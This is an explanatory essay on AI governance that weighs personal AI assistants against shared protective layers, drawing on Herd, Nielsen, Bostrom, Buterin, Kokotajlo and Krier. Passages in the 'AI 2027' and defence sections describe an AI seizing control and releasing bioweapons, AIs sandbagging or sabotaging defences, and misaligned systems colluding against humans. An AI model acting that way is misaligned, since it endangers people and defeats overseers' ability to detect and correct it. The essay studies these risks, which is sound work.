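# Combining widely held personal AI with a shared system that blocks catastrophic actions

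## Why personal AI for everyone may need a common layer of protection

A personal AI is an assistant that takes its instructions from one user. Some writers on AI policy want everyone to have a very capable one, because it would then be hard for any single person or government to dominate everyone else. But this would also give dangerous abilities to anyone inclined to misuse them, so these writers often propose a common layer of protection as well. This is a shared rule, device, institution or AI that blocks a short list of catastrophic actions, such as starting a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, and otherwise leaves users alone.

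Designs for such a layer differ mainly in how centralised they are. Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive technology has no central authority, while the night-watchman proposal relies on one superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) to keep the peace. Proposals in between include law built into every assistant, networks of public laboratories, locks in AI chips and a treaty between the United States and China. AI companies already run a partial version in the safeguards on their own products. In every design, a layer strong enough to stop anyone may also give its operator power over everyone. The designers want AI spread widely to avoid this single-controller problem, the danger that one person, group or system can impose its will on everyone else through AI.

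### Intent alignment and the choice of principals

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user wants, whatever the user's values are. The person or organization whose instructions an AI follows is called its principal. Value alignment is more ambitious. Developers would give the AI good values of its own, and it would act on them even when its makers or users disagreed.

Uncertainty about ethics is one reason to aim only for intent alignment, in which an AI tries to do what its principal wants. Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct, and people who share a theory still disagree about particular cases. A developer who builds one set of values into a very powerful system is relying on those values being right, and a system that holds firmly to mistaken values may resist correction. With an intent-aligned AI, the developer doesn't have to decide which moral theory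 is correct, and the AI changes course if its principal has second thoughts.

There is also a technical case for AI that follows instructions. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) proposes that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with human-level ability across the board) should aim to do what its principal means and check when in doubt. Nobody would then have to specify human values precisely and stably enough for a machine to act on them forever. The principal could also have the AI help keep itself aligned as it grows more capable. In the later *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd expects the approach to work less easily than he did before, but thinks developers are more likely to try it and describes it as already their main target in practice.

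The ethical question still remains, but it becomes a question of who the principals are. If the strongest AI answers to one company's board or one head of government, that principal's moral errors affect everyone. Spreading AI among many principals is one answer, since no single set of values then decides the outcome and people can resist each other's excesses. Worry about concentrated power is common. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* (2024), Herd writes that he learned from an interview with Buterin how much of the opposition to AI regulation comes from fear of centralised power. He says he had not previously thought this fear relevant to the risks of AGI, but now considers it highly relevant.

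Spreading AI among a million principals avoids depending entirely on one principal's decency, but it makes a great deal depend on the least decent of the million.

### Herd's argument: obedient AI, and disaster anyway

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd assumes that technical alignment succeeds and that AGIs reliably do as their principals tell them. He then argues in four steps that the second danger still leads to disaster.

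Herd argues that the first AGIs will follow orders because the people who run AGI projects like power and naturally prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. Instruction-following also looks technically safer than value alignment, and they can use even a weak version of that argument as an excuse to do what they already wanted to do.

Next, nobody stops the rivals in time. The holder of the first AGI could in principle use it to prevent anyone else from building one, which alignment writers call a pivotal act. Herd expects AI to improve fairly slowly from human level to something much stronger, so the people in control of an early AGI would have to break into rival projects' software, sabotage the work and then watch the world for new attempts. The plan could fail or escalate to nuclear war. Private holders may not dare to try it. Governments are more likely to, but their involvement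 also makes a nuclear response more likely.

AGI spreads, and soon the systems in use are capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each generation speeds up the development of the next.

The last step in the argument is that whoever attacks first will probably win, as Herd expects. A principal who wants to win can tell an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, improve itself there and devise weapons that nobody has prepared for. If ordinary factories are too visible, it can build underground or far from Earth. Better network security does not help much against an opponent that leaves the network. Herd compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players who play only once. Each player gains by turning on the others whatever they do, although all would do better if all held back, and with a single round the victims cannot retaliate.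 Herd fears that vicious people will attack while better ones are still hoping for peace. The outcome could be extinction or permanent dictatorship.

The comparison is a little loose. A holder who is content with peace, and sure that everyone else will show restraint, gains nothing from a ruinous war. Fear that someone else will attack first would push such a holder to attack, and that fear grows with the number of players. Herd's scenario therefore has two causes, malice and mutual fear, which call for different remedies.

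Herd considers several ways to avoid this danger. A few AGI holders with similar values might act jointly to prevent further proliferation. Humanity has so far survived the nuclear standoff, which resembles his scenario, though it has only nine participants. A coalition of loosely cooperating AGIs could watch everyone, perhaps using encryption to preserve privacy, but he does not know whether such encryption is possible. In a conclusion added after two days of discussion with readers, he writes that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might coexist for a time, though not indefinitely, and that the first groups to hold AGI will probably see the danger and attempt a pivotal act even at some risk. He hopes they will do so decently, by declaring a global moratorium on AGI development and proliferation, sharing the benefits widely to win over other governments, and enforcing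 the ban with their own AGI and as little force as possible. They would then use that AGI to solve value alignment and launch a superintelligence that acts on good values without a human principal.

The arrangement in Herd's conclusion is far from personal AI for everyone. The first holders are its common layer, and they are almost a single controller until the moratorium ends. Herd offers this as a hope and asks readers for reasons to think that people would behave so well.

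Readers disputed several of the premises, and the sharpest objection concerns the second and fourth steps. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because a winning attack is one. If pivotal acts are too hard, an attacker who wins cannot stop a new rival later. Herd answers that an act can be feasible but bloody, so cautious holders would put it off until it has become even bloodier or the worst person in the field does it first. This reply saves the argument but makes the outcome depend on how willing a few people are to act.

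Other critics doubt that attackers have so large an advantage. They say attack may be favoured in biology but not in every other domain. Herd cites Eli Tyre, who states the condition more exactly. Tyre says a pre-emptive act is needed only if conflict settles on a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if somebody can develop and use that technology cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds this plausible because of adverse selection, since an aggressor chooses the weapon and needs only one badly defended domain. However, a hidden factory would have to outgrow a coalition that may own most of the world's computing hardware, and the more self-improvement depends on hardware, the less likely the factory is to succeed. Some readers add that every principal would have superhuman advice, which would include warnings that a war of all against all is stupid. Such advice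 would help with frightened principals but do little to stop someone who wants the catastrophe.

### Nielsen: the danger lies in the power

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a contest between AGIs. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger from superintelligence is the power it confers, whether that power is held by humans or by machines that have escaped control. An obedient system is dangerous if it obeys a person who wants to kill millions.

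Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design and help release a highly contagious, highly lethal virus. Nielsen thinks training the system to refuse such requests is an unstable safeguard. Militaries, open-source groups and people who prize unrestricted inquiry will each draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge differently from a consumer company, and the techniques that produce a well-behaved model also help others build a less restrained one. Anyone with the hardware can also alter an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters have been published. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to make it far more helpful with pandemic agents. He thinks the underlying problem is that understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear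 goal, while a safe boundary around that understanding depends on shifting social agreement.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists, and its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. They attempted several attacks with chemical and biological weapons, killing dozens of people and injuring or otherwise affecting thousands. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police later found enough sarin to kill over four million people. Most groups with such aims have been less competent than Aum, and Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give them the competence they lack.

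How much this matters depends on whether it is possible to make what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than about 90% of people. No such recipe is known today, and nobody knows whether one is possible. One candidate he mentions is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists working towards them joined in a public warning in 2024 and abandoned the work. Their voluntary restraint is encouraging, but they were a small group of specialists with reputations to protect. Such restraint would be a much weaker defence if millions of people had AI assistants able to do the specialists' work.

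Nielsen takes seriously the reply that institutions will cope as they have before, by screening orders for genetic sequences, controlling laboratory equipment and policing suspects with AI's help. He expects this to go well in the short term, but worries that abilities could jump faster than institutions can respond and that defence can cost far more than attack. For example, anyone can start a fire for nothing, yet in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. He also argues that nobody can achieve fire safety by designing safe matches, because safety depends on a system's surroundings. Likewise, an aligned assistant is safe only in a world that has prepared for it.

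Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment work makes matters worse, because well-behaved products sell and the revenue funds the race to superintelligence. This is harder to establish, because he agrees that a safe superintelligence would need to be aligned, and we can't observe how the past few years would have gone without the training methods that made chatbots presentable. The case for a common layer requires only his weaker claim that filling the world with obedient AIs is not enough to make it safe.

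### The vulnerable world and the singleton

Nielsen's recipe for ruin is a stricter version of an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

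Three features define the semi-anarchic condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and some actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

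Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method, and deterrence would fail because a few people do not care about punishment. He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that these few people, the "apocalyptic residual", are enough to cause disaster. A Type-2a vulnerability arises when powerful actors have incentives to use a devastating technology, as they would if a nuclear first strike could safely disarm the enemy. Herd's malicious user fits the first type and his frightened holder fits the second. A layer that only polices individual users would leave states free to attack each other, and a treaty between states would not by itself stop a lone user.

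Bostrom estimates that improving people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%. This is because a new weapon might need hundreds of willing users or just one, and if one is enough, halving a large number still leaves far too many. He concludes that a general defence requires very effective preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. For the policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers step in when it flags a threat. This would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. The system might have to be in place before a threat appears, because there could be only hours or days of warning.

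Bostrom does not recommend building such a system. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to deny it confidently, and he does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks overall. The most important drawback he names for this discussion is that a world government creates a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology or interest group captures it, political progress may end.

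*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the extreme case, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. It need not be intrusive. Bostrom imagines a machine that people hardly notice from day to day because it only enforces certain background conditions, such as security. The most centralised designs for a common layer are close to this.

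A singleton can solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may fail to solve. But if it is bad, there are no competitors to overtake it, no neighbours to take in its refugees and no better example abroad for reformers to point to. A device that can only refuse help with pandemic agents is not a singleton by the same definition, since it cannot levy a tax or move a border. An agency that can defeat every rival and extend its own list of forbidden actions meets most of the definition.

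The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that if a singleton, one dominant AI system, is coming regardless, then alignment is the goal after all, because everything depends on what that system aims for. Nielsen replies that alignment is still a means to safety, and that work on it has probably made a singleton less likely while also hastening its arrival. He would rather build up defence and governance outside the AI companies, though he admits he sees no complete path to success that way.

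### How much protection is enough: an illustration

The case for a common layer of protection depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured, so the ones below are only illustrative. Bostrom supposes that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would cause mass destruction and can't be deterred. The example below uses that order of magnitude as a yearly chance.

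Suppose a million people use powerful assistants, each person has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of attempting a catastrophe, and every attempt succeeds unless something blocks it. With no protection, the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe in a given year is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. A shared layer that stops 99% of attempts would reduce each user's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to one in a hundred million, and the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe to about 1%.

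| Users | Expected attempts per year | Yearly risk without a layer | Yearly risk if the layer stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Near 100% | Near 100% |

In the last row, a billion users make about a thousand attempts a year, and a layer that stops 99% of them lets ten through. To bring the annual risk back to 1%, it would have to stop 99.999%. So a safeguard that looks excellent in a trial with a million users can give almost no protection once everybody has the technology. The risk also accumulates over time, and a steady 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century.

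The weakest assumption is that attempts and the layer's failures are independent. Copycats would cluster attempts in particular years, making some years quieter and others much worse. The layer's failures would cluster too, since a trick that gets one attacker past it may work for all of them. If a flaw disabled the layer for one year in every hundred on average, the yearly risk with a million users would rise from 1% to about 1.6%. The one-in-a-million figure matters even more. If real attempts are a thousand times rarer, because few people want mass death and fewer persist, then a billion users pose the same risk as a million do in the table, and the 99% layer is good enough again.

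### Four questions for any design

A shared system for blocking catastrophic actions raises the question of who writes its rules and who can change them. Almost everyone would forbid releasing a plague, and Bostrom limits his case for stronger policing to acts that a very large majority condemns. People agree much less on other cases, such as whether research on a dangerous virus counts as preparation for an attack. Someone has to decide those cases, and whoever can add to the list of forbidden actions can eventually forbid opposition.

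The layer has to detect danger early, because a weapon that one person can assemble at home leaves nothing to inspect until it is nearly too late. Factory emissions, by contrast, build up slowly, and inspectors can measure them afterwards. A layer built into the assistant can monitor the user's requests, but not the use of a model that somebody has copied and altered. Covering those models requires monitoring hardware, laboratories or people.

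A common layer of protection needs no force to refuse a request, but to enforce a moratorium of the kind Herd hopes for, it needs enough force to stop a government that will not comply, and perhaps enough to survive that government's response.

The example above counts only the attacks that the layer fails to block, but the layer could also become a weapon itself. With a million users, a 1% chance each year that whoever controls the layer turns it against everyone else would add about as much danger as those unblocked attacks. The victims would also have fewer ways to recover if the layer had already disarmed them.

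## Defensive technology without an enforcer: Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, set out a programme called d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023) to give everyone protection that no one controls. Engineers would make buildings, bodies, computers and public debate harder to damage, so that an attacker with a powerful assistant achieves less. No authority would read users' requests to their assistants or keep a list of forbidden actions. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential, since Buterin wants to speed up some technologies more than others.

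In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin says the technology should favour defence over attack without giving central authorities more power. He thinks these two conditions support each other. Switzerland could keep a very decentralised government partly because its mountains made invasion hard, while peoples on the open Eurasian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. Where attack is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who keeps power permanently. On this view, people who spread powerful AI and neglect defence are likely to end up with the single controller they wanted to avoid.

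Buterin also has some evidence that people dislike AI monopolies, even when safety is the reason for them. He ran nine polls on social media asking whether people would rather have one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. Majorities chose the delay in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The polls were small and mostly reached his followers, so they are weak evidence about the general public. His position has changed little since. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), Buterin, Sophia Dew and Binji Pande discuss "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

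### Four kinds of defence

Buterin uses "physical defence" mostly to mean resilience. He says that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation. Local solar power, local food production and satellite internet would let a town survive when national networks fail, so an attack would do less damage beyond its target. He is wary of weapons, even defensive ones, because people who develop them for a cause they support cannot control who uses them next.

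Biological defence consists of clean indoor air, early detection of new diseases and fast vaccines. Buterin used a windfall in Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, to help start Balvi, a fund that already pays for open-source research on air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests and vaccines.

In cyber defence, sandboxing confines each program, so that an attacker who breaks into one application does not gain control of the whole machine. Formal verification proves mathematically that code meets its specification. Zero-knowledge proofs let people prove facts about themselves, such as their citizenship, without revealing who they are. Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run. If bug-finding AI is openly available, developers can run it before releasing software and fix the flaws an attacker would have found later. He admits he is more optimistic than most security experts.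 His argument also depends on developers having bug-finders about as good as the attacker's, and checking software before release does little for old equipment that nobody updates.

Information defence deals with cases where people disagree about who the attacker is, such as rumours and propaganda. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, which displays a correction when users from across the political spectrum approve of it. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and prices reflect how likely bettors think each event is. Such tools make it harder for one attacker to turn people against each other or persuade them to ignore a real warning.

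### One engineered pathogen, step by step

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin imagined somebody releasing an airborne virus that has a long incubation period and kills 45% of the people it infects. Each case would infect an average of 18 others if nobody were immune (an R0 of 18). Today, he said, the virus would be in every major city before anyone began to respond.

In the better-prepared world Buterin describes, laboratories check wastewater for unusual pathogens, and software searches social media for clusters of people who say they feel ill. He thinks good analysis of public data might have caught Covid about a month earlier. Since anyone could run these tools, no government could hide an outbreak. But if the incubation period is long, the first people infected have no symptoms to post about. Wastewater testing could also miss the virus, because the standard method,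 PCR, only finds genetic sequences the tester already knows. Buterin acknowledges this limit and says detection needs more complex techniques.

The virus then has to spread through the air. Filters or ultraviolet lamps could clear a room of it in about a minute, instead of perhaps an hour now, and Buterin estimated that this might cut R0 from 18 to nine or less. An epidemic in which each case infects nine others still grows explosively. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he is more hopeful and combines several measures. Cleaner air cuts transmission by a factor of four, immediate detection of infection followed by staying at home cuts it by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system cuts it by a factor of 1.5. Together they cut transmission by a factor of 18, within his suggested range of 10 to 20.

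The table applies his estimates to the virus from the interview, starting from one case. It assumes that the measures work independently, so their effects multiply.

| Measures that work | Transmission divided by | New infections per case | Cases in the fifth round of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 | 1.9 million |
| Cleaner air, 2024 estimate | 2 | 9 | 59,000 |
| Cleaner air, 2025 estimate | 4 | 4.5 | 1,800 |
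| Quarantine and immune boost | 4.5 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Cleaner air and immune boost | 6 | 3 | 240 |
| All three, 2025 estimates | 18 | 1 | 1 |

With all three measures, infections only just stop growing, and if either cleaner air or quarantine fails, they grow quickly again. Quarantine is the easiest to undermine because it depends on people believing their test results and staying at home. An attacker could weaken quarantine without changing the virus, by spreading a rumour that the testers were faulty.

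Vaccines would have to stop the remaining spread. Buterin hopes that laboratories could make a vaccine within days of getting a new pathogen's genetic sequence, and that machines in every village could print it as a nasal spray. If each case still infected nine people, a perfect vaccine would have to reach about 89% of the population to stop the spread. A real one may be far from perfect, and Buterin notes that the first Covid vaccines reduced symptoms without really preventing transmission. The village machines might also help somebody make a pathogen, so someone would have to limit what they produce.

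Buterin illustrates the role of personal AI with a story about a pandemic in 2042. A man with an immune condition has an open-source assistant running on his own device. It combines readings from thousands of pocket air testers and sends him only to the safest restaurants, while cryptography protects the privacy of the people supplying the data. About 60% of the public wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home when they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months. The disease is only about five times worse than Covid, though, and much milder than the one in the interview.

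### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

Buterin's largest claim for defensive technology is that it could hold off a hostile superintelligence. He makes it in response to "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world, releases a dozen quietly spreading bioweapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but disputes this ending. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

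Buterin does not promise that humanity would win such a war, which he thinks would be extremely dangerous. He hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. He admits that his biological arguments do not cover mirror-image organisms or mosquito-sized drones, though he doubts that either would bring a sudden and complete victory.

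Buterin says his defences work only under three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. That AI must be unable to disable every country's defences at once by hacking. And it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody prepares. To meet this last condition, Buterin wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have an almost equally capable analyst on their side. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone, as an early version. If time is short, he would equip politicians, civil servants and programmers first.

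Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. His main comment is that in the darker ending nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone, so loyal assistants are not available. This is a good objection to Buterin's account of that scenario, but it matters less for d/acc as a companion to personal AI, where assistants are assumed to be intent-aligned. In that case, the attacker is someone like Nielsen's doomsday cultist, and most other assistants belong to people who do not want a plague.

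### Hardening targets or pursuing attackers

Buterin wants more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that stopping every attacker would require a hegemon with universal surveillance, and that a powerful AI could take over that surveillance and enforcement system and use it to attack. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis leads towards much stronger policing, while Buterin would try to make the world less vulnerable.

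Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better when there is a choice, but says that sometimes there is none. Societies deal with murder by pursuing murderers, because it isn't feasible to protect everyone so well that nobody can be killed. He would decide case by case, and he thinks that with superintelligence, the most powerful systems themselves must be trustworthy. Buterin had already conceded part of this in *My techno-optimism*, where he wrote that defensive technology does not work in every domain and that nobody wants a world of literal body armour. In 2025 he asked only for a larger share of defence to come from hardening. The two men disagree mainly about how much hardening can achieve.

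Murder is also a poor guide to catastrophes. Police usually act after a killing, and the prospect of arrest deters many other people, but not Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Buterin adds that nobody may be able to tell who released an engineered virus, so police might have no one to pursue. They would have to find the attacker beforehand, using the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes. This strengthens the case for hardening wherever it works, as it may against airborne disease. But Kokotajlo is right that some form of pursuit is the only defence left against a threat that nobody knows how to harden against.

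### Whether AI would build sound defences

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that Buterin's defences would come from AIs that might sabotage them. In "AI 2027", all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a vaccine would stop their takeover, they could avoid inventing it or produce a poor version. Demski doubts that more competition would solve this, because even a thousand companies would train their systems by similar methods on similar data. He adds that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan of attack than any that people can list, so showing that each known plan might fail does little to show that a takeover would fail.

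The researcher Tom Davidson answers that people could detect sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could support many impressive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it, and that people would never agree that the gaps proved bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thinks a company whose whole staff wanted the defences would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepts that this would be a different situation and says he had imagined leaders who trusted their AI.

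Davidson's test would help, but only with ideas that human experts can think of themselves. It would not reveal a subtle weakness in a filter or a defence that no human had imagined.

Finnveden also warns that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why none of them would side with humans instead, since one informer could expose the rest and people could use legal institutions to make a credible offer. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough or could judge which AI was telling the truth.

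If assistants obey their users, they will not form a coalition to sabotage the defences. Demski's point about similar training still applies in a weaker form, because assistants that learned from the same data may overlook the same flaw. An attacker who found it could get through everyone's defences at once.

### Whether the defences would arrive in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that anyone builds defences before a problem appears. He makes this general point in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, where he says he has not yet read Buterin's essay. He asks where he can find an AI that talks people out of psychosis caused by AI, and why nobody built it before the problem appeared. He writes that even after Covid, governments did not invest heavily in preventing the next pandemic or shut down gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens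 more dangerous to study them.

Buterin's own experience supports much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that vaccine work had stalled after the pandemic, and that hardly anyone was installing air filters, though experts agreed on their value. He thought many such measures needed no coercion and would cost perhaps $5 billion of public money at most. If governments neglect cheap, uncontroversial defences just after a pandemic, they seem unlikely to build expensive ones against a danger nobody has seen.

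His later proposals are meant to change incentives. In *d/acc: one year later* he suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would have a strong reason to pay for security, although legislatures would have to pass the rule and courts enforce it. He also supports new ways to fund open-source projects that have no obvious business model. In one, called deep funding, human jurors compare a small sample of projects and competing AI models extend their judgments to the rest. This could help divide the money sensibly, but somebody would still have to provide it.

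The other dispute about time is how far behind the leader a defender can be. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects making it trustworthy to take more than three months. Davidson replies that both an AI takeover and a broad build-up of physical infrastructure would take years, so being six months behind seems fine. If Davidson is right, one careful laboratory could protect a world in which the others had failed, and merging all the laboratories into one project would remove that protection.

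Davidson's reply is convincing if the attacker needs robot factories and an army, but much less so if the attacker uses a virus. The attacker then needs one laboratory while the defenders need filters in hundreds of millions of rooms, so slow construction hurts the defenders more. Hacking and persuasion require little construction, so its slowness matters little for them.

The size of the gap also depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. Buterin said in his interview that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, while faster growth widens it. In 2023 he had called a balance of power among many AIs "an inherently unstable equilibrium". His evidence was Ethereum, whose community had to work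 deliberately to cut the share of the network running on its most popular software from above 70% to under 45%. His claim about the second-strongest AI is the weakest part of his reply to "AI 2027" because it depends on the kind of balance he had doubted.

### Rules, detection, force and abuse

Hardening needs far fewer rules than a system that blocks requests. An air filter removes a terrorist's virus and a natural one in the same way, so nobody has to decide whether the person who made it had a legitimate reason. Someone still has to decide, for example, which genetic sequences should set off the air testers, who issues their software updates and what the vaccine printers may make. Buterin wants the designs and code to be open so that outsiders can check them. Information defence is harder to keep neutral because people disagree about who is attacking whom.

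The defences do not depend on the attacker's assistant, so they work just as well when somebody has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model. However, they detect attacks late, since the first sign may be the virus in the air or the sewers. Hardening also does not directly reduce the number of attempts. If a billion users made a thousand attempts a year, as in the earlier illustration, the defences would have to survive all of them, including those designed to get past filters.

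Because d/acc uses no force, it cannot stop a government from building weapons or a private group from building a hidden factory. Kokotajlo points out that secure networks would not save France from a much larger army of robots. Buterin considers militaries and groups close to them the main source of danger. He supports an international treaty on the most advanced AI hardware and, if stronger measures prove necessary, a way to pause industrial AI chips worldwide. Both would need the kind of central agreement that the rest of his programme avoids.

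Defences such as air filters would be hard to turn against the people they protect. Networks of sensors are more dangerous because they could reveal who was in which room, so people's privacy would depend on the cryptography working. Buterin warns that governments could get lazy and all depend on Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. If many countries bought their sensors, software updates and police drones from the same company, that company could gain the power over everyone that d/acc is supposed to prevent.

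## Law as the outer limit on every assistant: Séb Krier's nested alignment

Buterin's defences would protect people from an attack but would not stop an assistant from helping to plan one. Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, would rely on the law to prevent such help. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), an essay giving his personal views, he imagines that everyone has an AI agent, an assistant that can act for its user as well as answer questions. The agents settle most everyday conflicts between their users by bargaining. Governments do less than they do today but still forbid some actions outright, and no agent may help with those, whatever its user wants.

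### Bargaining over fumes

When a diesel truck drives down a street, the residents breathe the fumes and the haulier pays nothing for the harm. Economists call such a cost an externality, and governments usually respond with bans or taxes. The economist Ronald Coase argued that the two sides could make a private deal instead if bargaining cost little. It rarely does, because somebody has to find everyone affected, agree terms with them and make sure the haulier pays. Krier thinks these "transaction costs" are the main reason societies hand such conflicts to central planners, who can't know how much each resident minds.

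Krier expects agents to do this work for almost nothing. In his example, a family's agent knows that their child has asthma, so it asks diesel trucks for a high "clean air fee" to use the street. The truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and takes the cheaper option. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest route to hospital, the other residents' agents drop their fees to zero or even pay to clear the road for her.

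Some invented figures show why cheap bargaining matters. Suppose 39 of the street's 40 households would put up with the truck for 5p each, and the family with the asthmatic child wants £3, making £4.95 in total. If a detour costs the haulier £4, the truck goes round. If it costs £8, the haulier pays every household what it asked for, drives through and saves £3.05. A ban would force the £8 detour to prevent £4.95 of harm, and with no rule the truck would do £4.95 of harm to save £4. But if agreeing terms took 10p of somebody's time per household, bargaining would cost £4, more than the £3.05 gained from the deal.

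A resident might also hold out for an absurd sum. Krier's example is a developer who wants to build in a residential neighbourhood. Homeowners could form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says owners gain nothing by overstating their minimum, because everyone receives the same price and an inflated offer may make the deal fail. That is true only if no single owner can change the price, and the owner with the highest minimum may be able to. Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim, so that exaggeration costs them money.

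Bargaining can't settle who has to pay whom in the first place. If residents have a right to clean air, the haulier must pay them, but if the haulier has a right to use the road, the residents must pay to keep trucks away. Both rules allow a deal, but they make different people richer. A poor farmer may accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs the cash. Krier calls the starting allocation a constitutional choice and would leave it to existing law and democratic politics. For some community decisions, he would replace money with equal votes.

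A reader of the Cosmos Institute blog, which published the essay, worried that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe its enforcers. Krier wants governments or charities to provide basic agents for people who can't afford them. This would let everyone take part in the market, but it would not protect people with basic agents from someone with a much better one.

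### Britain's Scaling Trust programme

The British government is already paying for research on this kind of bargaining. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put nearly £50 million into *Scaling Trust*, a programme to help AI agents coordinate securely for their users. Krier thanks Alex Obadia, who wrote the programme's thesis, for comments on his essay. Like Krier, Obadia (2026) expects AI to sharply reduce Coase's transaction costs and prefers a world of many agents, each representing its user, to a single all-powerful AI.

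ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. The agency planned to support three research centres, four to six teams building tools, and four to 12 other research teams. The tools are open-source agents and components that work out what a user wants, negotiate, reason about security and produce reports that others can verify. The researchers are looking for ways to establish trust between agents in the physical world, and for mathematical guarantees of security, where engineers now rely mostly on tests.

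ARIA is also building an "Arena", where teams will compete to test how well agents handle such tasks. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are partners in the Arena, which should open in early 2027. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust Arena* notice put the contract at up to £10 million over up to three years.

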